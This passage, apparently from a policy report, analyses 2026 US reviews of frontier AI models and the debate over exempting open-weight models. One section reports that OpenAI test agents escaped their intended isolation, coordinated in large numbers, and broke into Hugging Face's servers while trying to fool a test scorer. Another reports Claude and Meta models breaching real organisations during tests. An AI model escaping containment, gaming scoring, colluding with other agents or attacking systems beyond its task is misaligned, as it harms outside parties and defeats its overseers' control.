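CAISI then did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. The company announced that night that all three versions would go public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Axios reported that a White House official disputed the term "green light" and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The June order does rule out reading its review as a licence requirement. Still, the official's statement is hard to reconcile with a customer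 list that officials had approved name by name, or with what another official had said on 13 June about models at Mythos's level.

This history probably explains why officials later used GPT-5.6 as the standard for open-weight models. They had tested it, restricted it and then accepted its general release. GPT-5.6 was also easier to use for comparison than Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could try. But officials had accepted it as a hosted product, with safeguards that the weights alone would lack.

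### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI tested both Fable's safeguards and GPT-5.6, but by then it could not publish its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including Cairncross, had told it to pause public reports on AI models while they put the June order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. Some people in the administration thought the June order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

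The pause made the events of June harder to judge, because CAISI could not publish a report to clarify them. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have thought so, but if the old safeguards were that good, it is unclear why the government needed the models offline for 18 days.

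The loss of CAISI's public reports was greater for open-weight models, because the reports had compared leading Chinese models with American ones, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI resume publishing, according to his office's announcement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In his letter, Budd (2026) cited those comparisons and CAISI's published research on security vulnerabilities as examples of the unit's contributions. Without new reports, outsiders had to rely on developers and private testers to learn how fast open-weight models were catching up.

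### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 8 July, the day before GPT-5.6 went public, OpenAI restarted a series of hacking tests on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It used weaker safeguards than customers get, to see what the models could do. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet anyway and over the next few days broke into Hugging Face's servers.

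Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, investigated the incident independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another against OpenAI's intentions. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. An agent here is one running copy of a model, so all 700 could have been copies of the two models that OpenAI named in July.

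The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, after the agents had moved on to its internal research systems, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

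An internal research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The incident doesn't disprove that, because another model led the attack and hundreds of agents pooled their work, a setup OpenAI had not used when it assessed Sol.

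The agents were trying to cheat on a test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. They gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

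The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that the report discloses any important removals. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. Their work therefore independently supports the number of agents and messages, but the account of how OpenAI detected and handled the incident comes from the company.

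Other developers then looked for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. The review had missed some transcripts, and a later search found a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic attributes to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta confirmed on 6 August that one of its own models had breached an unnamed company and altered its internal environment, Fortune (2026) reported. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and that the incident involved no escape or sophisticated attack, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The incident is less alarming than the OpenAI case as evidence of skill, but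 it reflects just as badly on how companies run their tests.

The 30-day review would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities.

### The same measures applied to downloaded weights

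If Anthropic had put Fable's weights online on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have had a stronger legal basis but much less effect. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them probably counts as releasing technology. A letter that reached a developer before publication could therefore be lawful and effective. After publication, the legal basis may also weaken, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. It is not settled whether that exemption covers weights that anyone can download.

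The new Anthropic classifier that ended the dispute would not have protected an open-weight model either, because an attacker running downloaded weights could leave it out. The attacker could also avoid most of the protections that OpenAI described for GPT-5.6, such as pausing a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews it, or examining an account's past conversations.

The developer of an open-weight model could copy part of OpenAI's staggered release by keeping the weights on its own servers, letting 20 approved companies use the model from there, and publishing the weights after two weeks. This would give defenders a head start until publication. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the internal model that had led the attack on Hugging Face because it still had sole control of them.

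Officials had suspended public testing, the one measure from June that would remain useful after people have downloaded an open-weight model. A CAISI report on what such a model can do to a hospital's network would not stop anyone from using the model, but the hospital would know what to prepare for.

After the shutdown, some companies began to advertise models that Washington could not switch off, and the US defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted to "control their fate", according to Lawfare. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, running on its own machines, to fight back while OpenAI's agents were in its systems.

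## The finished framework leaves out open-weight models, early August 2026

On Monday 3 August, two days after the deadline in the June order, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports the same confirmation and no more detail. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* adds that officials were still working out with companies which metrics to use and how to disclose results. The official therefore seems to have meant that the text was finished, though there was perhaps no working procedure yet.

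Officials briefed companies at the White House the next day. By that evening, people who knew what was said there were telling reporters that the framework left out open-weight models.

### The briefing of 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia sent representatives, according to the New York Times report *White House readies AI framework to review security risks* (McCabe, Isaac and colleagues, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds a variety of smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The reports of a larger and a smaller group could both be right, since *White House plans to keep AI framework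 under wraps* (Axios, 2026) refers to several staff-level meetings that day.

Officials showed the companies the document but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they left without a copy and were "essentially relying on memory", Axios reported in September. When two news outlets word a provision differently, their sources may have remembered it differently.

It is also unclear how much the leading companies knew before the briefing. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent back edits in late July. But on the morning of the briefing, Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Axios also reported in September that companies had returned a marked-up draft, so Semafor's sources probably meant that the companies had not seen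 the finished version.

The framework may not be finished. Officials asked for feedback at the meeting, and one person told McCabe and colleagues that the rules were "almost complete". Forlini calls the text the current draft and reports talk of a later event, perhaps to continue the discussion. But according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote a framework they did not intend to publish.

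### What the framework reportedly contains

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports more specifically that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that performance benchmarks show whether a model has them. This focus is closer to that of the June order, which relies on hacking ability alone and has no closed-source condition. Neither account gives the score a model would need to be covered. Axios and Fortune's Nolan report that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

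Axios also reported that the government would protect models during the review by keeping them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. It said "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to restrict their use of the model while officials tested it. That would be a major new constraint, because companies use unreleased models internally.

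The phrase could also refer to government employees. The June order requires the framework to address insider risk when the government has access to a model, and limiting which officials can use the model would do that. This reading seems more likely, because a developer would struggle to fix the problems testers found if its engineers couldn't use the model for a month. The mention of storage also hints that the government would hold a copy of the model, though the high-security environment could be the developer's own.

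Various administration officials would carry out the review, rather than a single office or agency, according to Axios. The Chinese business outlet Yicai names Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick as joint leaders of the work with AI companies (高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). That list does not match the June order, which put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the framework and gave Cairncross and Lutnick only consulting roles. Yicai may have been describing the administration's AI policy more generally. Companies were still confused in September, when Axios' sources said the unanswered questions included how to approach the government and who there would review or have access to a model.

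Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, people familiar with the discussions told Axios. Nolan contrasts these near-final models with early checkpoints, copies saved partway through training. The preference makes sense for testing, because later training can add hacking skills that an early checkpoint lacks, and the final safeguards may not exist until near the end. But a nearly finished product then has to wait while officials test it, and the developer has little time to retrain the model if officials find a problem.

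The wait is up to 30 days, as in the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) instead says companies hand over models "at least 30 days" before release, but this is probably a mistake.

Axios could not establish which organisations would get early access as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify. A person familiar with the matter told McCabe and colleagues that the list of partners would stay private.

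Axios found that the text companies saw in August also had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents a model causes before its release. This gap is surprising because an unreleased model had recently led the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which companies it covers, and the trouble with "state-of-the-art"

People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to work with the administration, because their models are among the most powerful. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, might not have to. Nvidia's open-weight models would be exempt. Axios also reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

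The framework exempts Meta's open-weight models, but the company's Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, so it could avoid review only by not being advanced enough. Yet the break-in that Meta confirmed that same week shows that a model can do real damage without being state-of-the-art. The framework could cover some of Google's models and not others, since the company sells closed Gemini models and gives away the weights of its Gemma models.

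The Journal's sources expected developers and the White House to disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. If a company builds a small, cheap model that writes exploits as well as Mythos did in April, it can reasonably say that the model is not state-of-the-art, because larger models, perhaps including its own, now do better. Officials can reply that the model could still break into the systems that worried them in April, such as those of banks and hospitals, whose defences may not have improved much since.

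They could also disagree about which tests count. A specialised model might do poorly on general benchmarks and very well on hacking ones. Google seems to have avoided that argument with 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model from its lighter Flash series. Forlini reports that the company said on 21 July that it had given the government access before release, without waiting for a decision on whether the model was advanced enough.

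Other developers will probably do the same when in doubt. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns arose after release. Developers have to decide whether to submit a model before they know what officials think, and officials can judge that decision in hindsight. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell of the Daily Signal that nobody has a great understanding of what would put their model "in the penalty box".

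OpenAI had wanted a firmer framework. On the day of the briefing, SiliconANGLE quoted its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, as hoping for a national framework "with defined criteria, timelines" and a process for deploying models quickly. A source told Axios in September that the definition basically amounted to the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. That may work for three companies that talk to officials every week, but it gives little help to a company without that contact.

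### Two separate protections for open models

The reported exemption has two parts, which apply at different times.

Officials do not plan to review open models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people told POLITICO the exclusion applies to "open-source or open-weight models". This removes most of the doubt about the phrase "closed-source" in the definition. A developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training code private is outside the review. It is less clear whether such a developer could ask for a review anyway, and Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know.

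According to Axios, the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. An official could not, for example, cite the framework as grounds for telling Hugging Face to take down a model or a hospital to stop running one. But like the no-licensing clause in the June order, this statement applies only to the document it appears in. The Commerce Department can still use export law, as Lutnick did against Anthropic in June.

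Officials could end the exclusion without contradicting the statement, so it doesn't settle whether open models will stay outside the review. If they reviewed an open-weight model for 30 days before its developer published the weights, the framework would still place no restriction on the released model.

The administration gave no public reason for the exclusion. The closest it came was Cairncross's endorsement of open models in Las Vegas on the day of the briefing, which Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes as one of his clearest in public. He said they had a "tremendous role", according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. His endorsement explains why the administration would not want to burden American open developers, but he was promoting their models, not defending a particular rule.

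Journalists mostly attributed the exemption to competition. The AFP report *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) said it was probably meant to help the United States keep up with China. Trump had told reporters the week before that he did not want restrictions to make the country "come in second to China". Tech Brew also favoured this explanation, but noted that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which would make reviewing them fairly ineffective.

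A simpler explanation is that officials did not yet think open models were dangerous enough to include. Dahlkamp and colleagues write that these models lacked the advanced capabilities of the top American ones. If that was the reason, the exemption would end once open models caught up.

Lobbying may have played a part too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before the briefing, Mitchell reports, and Nvidia staff attended the meetings on 4 August. Neither Mitchell nor Axios reports that Huang asked for the exemption, so the timing is only suggestive.

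### The complaint about uneven treatment

A closed developer that takes part in the review may have to hold back a nearly finished model for a month, while a competitor with an equally good open-weight model can publish it without waiting. McCabe and colleagues thought the exemption could be a boon for companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and named Meta as one that has used open models to compete with them.

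Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a related complaint. He wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. That uncertainty may well do more harm than the delay itself. Open competitors are usually some months behind, so they would rarely overtake a closed model during a 30-day delay. But a company that cannot tell its customers when the next model will arrive, or which of them will get it first, can lose business even if the review ends early.

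The exemption could also help Chinese companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution on "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models". Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said Chinese open-source companies could get a "boost, which is probably not what they want".

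Some developers of open models think the framework is unfair to them, rather than to closed developers. They told Nolan that leaving them out could push customers towards closed models that appear "government-approved". A bank's security department might well prefer a model that the NSA has examined to one that no government agency has, whatever the review involved. On this view, closed developers get a useful endorsement in return for a month's delay.

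The effect on Chinese competition depends on why customers choose Chinese models. Before the briefing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration that inconsistent policy on American models gave customers a reason to move to foreign ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that price and ease of fine-tuning mattered more, though he agreed that unpredictable regulation made things worse. DoorDash's leadership, for instance, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A month's delay in the release of a closed American model would be unlikely to change such plans.

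The White House did not answer the complaint directly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told McCabe and colleagues only that companies that joined were "putting American innovation, security, and cyber defense first". Not all the closed developers demanded equal treatment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI's signature seems inconsistent with Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published on 22 July. The company may have wanted to avoid looking as if it was asking Washington to hinder its cheaper competitors.

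### Chinese models and the other tools

Officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face the tests either, according to a Bloomberg report that The Standard summarises. These open models worried the administration most, and McCabe and colleagues name Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the developers of greatest concern.

Removing the exemption would not have brought Chinese open-weight models into the framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, the advanced open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. A source familiar with the discussions said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that.

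A Chinese developer would also have a strong reason to refuse, because taking part would mean submitting an unreleased model to a process in which the NSA, an American intelligence agency, has a leading role. McCabe and colleagues thought it unlikely that Chinese companies or Beijing would agree. American officials can still test a Chinese open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI has done, but by then anyone can download it.

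Hoefer described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. The administration had been considering several such restrictions for some time. In 2025 it discussed an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would have put the burden on cloud providers, which are subject to American law, rather than on developers in China.

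The Commerce Department considered restrictions based on supply-chain risk. It also considered using its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to do certain business with. According to Axios, a listing would effectively have stopped Americans from accessing the models without a licence. The NSA and ONCD considered an advisory discouraging people from using Chinese models.

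None of these efforts had succeeded by the summer. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped the earlier ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and support for a ban was growing again by 20 July. According to The Decoder, The New York Times later reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban.

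Meanwhile, senior officials were building a case about distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported on 24 July that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American technology. Bessent and other officials also alleged theft, but OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. An intellectual property case would also give the government a reason to act against a Chinese model without having to show it was good at hacking.

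A ban would hurt research in the United States. Venkatasubramanian told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open weights more freely than closed models. China might also limit access itself. Bresnick told Gioino that people in China were already talking about denying foreigners its most advanced models. If that happened, American companies could keep running the versions they had already downloaded but would stop getting better ones.

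### An exemption that officials might revisit

The exclusion of open-weight models was provisional from the start. At the briefing, officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the framework to these models, Mitchell reported on 5 August. People familiar with the discussions told McCabe and colleagues that the policy could change as the technology advanced. Xinhua, summarising American press reports the same day, wrote that an open-weight model might have to be reviewed later if there was a breakthrough in its capabilities.

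These three accounts all come from the same day's meetings and may come from a single remark. They fit the explanation that officials had left open models out because of the models' current abilities, not on principle. But none of the accounts includes a date for the change or a level of ability that would trigger it.

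## The plan to include open-weight models, reported on 12 August 2026

Eight days after the White House briefing, WIRED reported that officials expected to end the exemption for open-weight models. The details here come from the fullest second-hand account of that article, *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), which the Chinese outlet Phoenix Technology published on 13 August. It separates a White House official's remarks from those of unnamed sources but gives both in Chinese, so the exact English wording is uncertain.

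### What the official said and what others added

The official told Inner Loop, a WIRED column, that the framework would probably include open models in the coming months. The official said they would be added and tested before release once they had the same "frontier" capabilities as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official also said that the framework was still voluntary, largely because Trump insists that formal regulation would only help China catch up.

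WIRED's unnamed sources said officials would almost certainly revise the framework. The White House had hoped to settle the matter with a single executive action, they said, but AI models were improving so fast that officials had to keep updating the rules.

Some officials also worried about a double standard if only closed models could get official recognition. Businesses might hesitate to use an unrecognized open model, even a cheaper one, and American companies might then lose interest in building open models. Developers had made much the same complaint to Fortune's Nolan after the briefing.

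Other parts of the government found the framework too vague, so they wanted fuller arrangements with the leading AI companies. According to Phoenix Technology, those companies could become formal partners in the testing programme as a result. That would do little to help developers of open models, most of whom have much less contact with officials.

Later coverage added almost no new facts. PYMNTS explained why the change mattered to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing between AI suppliers. Darth Sahara, who relied on another website's summary of the WIRED article, mostly warned readers not to treat a plan as a requirement. Neither cited a second official or a document, so their articles do not independently confirm WIRED's report.

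The best independent support is Mitchell's report a week earlier that officials were considering the change. Officials may have decided in the following days, or the official who spoke to WIRED may have been more confident than the others.

### An expectation, with no published rule

The official reportedly gave no date beyond "the coming months". As Darth Sahara pointed out, in mid-August there was no revised text, public threshold, list of qualifying models or announcement that reviews of open models had begun. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covered as an unanswered question.

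It is also hard to tell whether the change has happened, because the framework is unpublished. Officials could revise it and tell only the companies they work with, so the lack of a public revision is weak evidence that the text is unchanged.

The reported plan would let developers of open-weight models into a voluntary review. They had no duty to take part in August, and the plan would not create one. In July, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 to the public, a White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". However, Phoenix Technology's summary describes officials worrying about the effects of "compulsory" testing for up to 30 days. The word may be a loose translation, or the officials may have thought that companies would feel unable to refuse.

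### Two readings of the GPT-5.6 level

The official's condition is ambiguous because it refers to particular models but describes their capabilities as "frontier". The frontier is the level of the best models at a given time, so it rises whenever a developer produces something better, while GPT-5.6 will stay about as good at hacking as it was in July.

If the standard is fixed, the review would include any open-weight model that matches GPT-5.6, however old GPT-5.6 is by then. If the standard rises over time, the review would include only those that match the best closed models of the day. In August the difference was small, since GPT-5.6 had been public for about a month, but closed models were already improving. Two days before WIRED's report, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that OpenAI had just delayed its next model, Astra, because it reached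 critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

By December OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose an American company finishes an open-weight model on 1 December, and the model is exactly as good at hacking as GPT-5.6. On the fixed reading, the model qualifies. The company can volunteer it for review, and if officials use the full 30 days, the company can publish the weights on 31 December at the earliest. It may have to wait longer if trusted partners get the model before the public does.

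Under the moving reading, the same model is out of date and does not qualify, so the company can publish the weights on 1 December without review. Attackers could do just as much with the weights under either reading. If they could have used GPT-5.6 to break into a hospital's systems in July, the hospital is no safer in December unless someone has fixed its software, even though a better closed model now exists.

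If the threshold is read as moving with the best models, the plan could be meaningless. Open-weight models that stay some months behind the best closed ones would never qualify, so they would remain exempt in practice even if officials deleted the exemption from the text. If the threshold is read as fixed, more and more models would reach it, including small and cheap ones. James Sanders had already seen this problem in the June order's threshold.

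There is some evidence for each reading. The official named two models, which would have been unnecessary if the level was that of the best models at any given time. The June order also fits the fixed reading fairly well, because it uses a threshold of hacking ability that stays the same until the NSA changes it. But PYMNTS describes the condition as "frontier-level capabilities", and the framework reportedly covers closed models only if they are "state-of-the-art", which is a moving standard. The official may not have been thinking as far ahead as December. The fixed reading makes more sense for security, though, because it depends on what a model can do to its targets.

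A fixed standard for open-weight models would also treat them more strictly than closed models if officials kept the moving standard for closed ones. In December, a closed model at the GPT-5.6 level would probably no longer be state-of-the-art, so its developer could skip the review, while an equally capable open-weight model would qualify for it. This would reverse the double standard that critics complained about in August, when they said closed models faced a wait and open ones did not. Officials could defend the difference on the ground that a closed developer can withdraw its model later.

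Naming GPT-5.6 has a practical advantage because officials have already tested it. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued before Trump returned to office that the capabilities of closed models were a good indicator of what open-weight models might be able to do. If that still holds, officials have a fair idea of what an open-weight model at the GPT-5.6 level could do, and they can warn hospitals and banks before anyone builds one.

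### Who would decide, and who would take part

The June order lets the director of the NSA decide which models, closed or open, are covered frontier models. But the official's condition compares a model with two commercial products, and no account of WIRED's report explains who would make that comparison or which tests they would use. Developers cannot determine on their own whether a model qualifies, because the government's tests are classified.

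Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework. So the developers the plan would affect most are likely to know the least about how to take part.

If a single company such as Nvidia trains a model and publishes the weights, that company would presumably submit it. But open models do not always have a clear owner. Volunteers at several universities might train one together on shared computers, and dozens of them might have copies of the weights before the model is finished. There might be no organisation that could sign a confidentiality agreement for everyone, or promise that nobody would publish the weights during the 30 days.

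Models derived from other models are a bigger problem because they are common. Suppose a three-person security firm downloads an open-weight model slightly below the GPT-5.6 level and trains it further on examples of exploits until it passes that level. The original developer has released nothing new and may not know the firm exists. A dangerous model can therefore be released without review if officials expect only original developers to submit models, but officials may receive far more models than they can test if they expect submissions from everyone who modifies one.

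It is unclear whether the framework's reported protection for released open models would cover the security firm's version. The firm could say it was using a released model, while officials could say the firm had made a new one.

A similar problem arises when a company sells a model as a closed product and publishes the weights some months later. Officials who reviewed the closed version may see no need to review the model again, even though that version had filters and account monitoring that publication would remove.

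It is also unclear whether foreign developers could take part. Phoenix Technology describes the existing framework as one for American laboratories, but its account of the official's condition refers to open models in general. Darth Sahara did not expect an answer until a revised framework came out. Chinese companies would probably refuse, but developers in allied countries, such as Mistral in France, might be more willing. Those developers would probably want to know whether they could also show their models to their own governments, and Conner lists sharing models with other governments among the things the framework leaves unclear.

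It is also unclear what developers of open models would gain from the review. The White House official who spoke to Axios in July denied that the government gives AI models approval or clearance, while the worry about a double standard assumes that reviewed models get some kind of official approval. If customers believe the official, an open model loses little by staying outside the review. If they treat the review as a seal of approval anyway, developers of open models have a commercial reason to want it, but those whose models are below the GPT-5.6 level will still be unable to get it.

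### The arguments over inclusion

The main argument for inclusion is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Darth Sahara concludes that assessing such a model before it spreads matters much more than trying to restrict it afterwards. Some of the strongest supporters of open models accept the premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face also signed, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

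The signatories argue instead that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws. They add that people can also break into or misuse closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. These are good reasons not to ban open-weight models, but weaker reasons to oppose a voluntary test that ends after a month. The letter was written before WIRED's report and does not discuss such a test.

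The letter calls for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", which a government review could provide. But it also says protections should be tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and a developer could cite that phrase to argue that officials should wait until a released model has hurt someone. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit that argument well, because OpenAI had never released the model that led it.

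Darth Sahara has a more practical reservation, that a business could not learn from a federal review whether its own use of a model was safe. The risk also depends on what the business connects the model to. For example, a bank might give a reviewed model access to customer records and let it run commands on the bank's internal network. Officials who tested the model on their own computers would have learned little about that arrangement, so the bank would still have to do its own testing.

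The most obvious drawback of testing is delay. Some administration officials privately told WIRED that testing for up to 30 days could hold back the technology, according to Phoenix Technology. These seem to be the same officials who worried that leaving open models out would discourage American companies from building them, so they saw drawbacks both in testing open models and in leaving them out. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer can refuse to take part. Still, a month matters more to a small company that is waiting for customers than to one with several other products to sell, and a small company may also have fewer staff to answer officials' questions.

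The delay could also help Chinese developers. If an American company waits for a review and a Chinese competitor does not, the Chinese model has up to a month to win customers. The July letter had already warned that "premature restrictions" on open models could drive innovation overseas. When discussing the original exemption, Kyle Chan pointed out to Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese ones overlap, which suggests that this competition is real.

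People who worry about a double standard can still argue that a review might help American open models compete with Chinese ones. It could also hurt them, and the effect probably depends on the customer. A start-up that wants the cheapest model today is unlikely to wait for a government test, but a bank may spend longer than 30 days on its own checks anyway.

Other critics doubt that a review would achieve anything. Tech Brew's point that safeguards can be removed is a good objection to a review that only checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. It is less convincing against one that measures hacking ability, because that ability remains after someone removes the refusals. If officials learn that a forthcoming model can break into a common type of hospital server, they can get the flaw it exploits fixed before the weights are public.

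The objection that other developers can skip the check, as Chinese ones probably would, is harder to answer. If a Chinese company publishes a model at the GPT-5.6 level in the same week that officials begin testing an American one, attackers can use the Chinese model immediately. Officials would still learn something about the American model from the review, but it would not delay attackers from getting that level of hacking ability.

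Officials do have tools that don't require China's cooperation. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) tells agencies to use their existing powers to keep foreign adversaries from exploiting critical technology systems. It lists a Commerce Department programme on information technology and its supply chains as one of the tools. Such powers might keep a Chinese model out of an American power company, but they would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack that company. They are therefore not a substitute for testing models before release.

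This objection is most serious if Chinese developers reach the GPT-5.6 level well before American open developers do, because most of the damage that a review could prevent might already have happened. If an American open model reaches that level first, a month of testing gives defenders a head start.

### The administration's stance on open models

The administration had been promoting open models for more than a year when the plan was reported. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for developers to make open models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). Shortly before the exemption became public, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open models to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", Tech Brew reported.

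Wanting people everywhere to use American open models is compatible with testing the most capable ones first, but the two aims are in some tension. A developer taking part would have to withhold its model for weeks from everyone except officials and perhaps a few trusted partners. Testing might also show that a model was too dangerous to publish, and officials have not said what they would want the developer to do in that case.

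The strategy of August 2026 suggests less enthusiasm for open-weight models, or at least less attention to them. It updates the government's list of critical and emerging technologies, the fields in which agencies are supposed to maintain American leadership. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the document mentions neither open weights nor open-source software development. The list has 14 critical areas (Stan counted 15). One is AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields include "foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

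This omission is weak evidence that the administration has changed its mind about open models. The entry on foundation models does not distinguish between open and closed ones, so it can cover both. Most entries on the list are technologies, such as lasers and fusion energy, whereas publishing weights is a way of distributing one. The White House also says the subfields are illustrative and "not meant to be comprehensive".

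However, the list does include "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities". The government therefore wants the country to lead in roughly the same skills that the review is supposed to detect before release. The two aims may be compatible, because the skills are useful for defence and for the government's own hacking. But wanting to lead gives officials a reason to care who gets such a model first, and everyone gets an open-weight model at the same time.

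The strategy leaves the details to later plans for each technology, which the White House science office and the National Security Council are to coordinate. Stan expected the AI plan to settle whether open-weight models count as a national priority.

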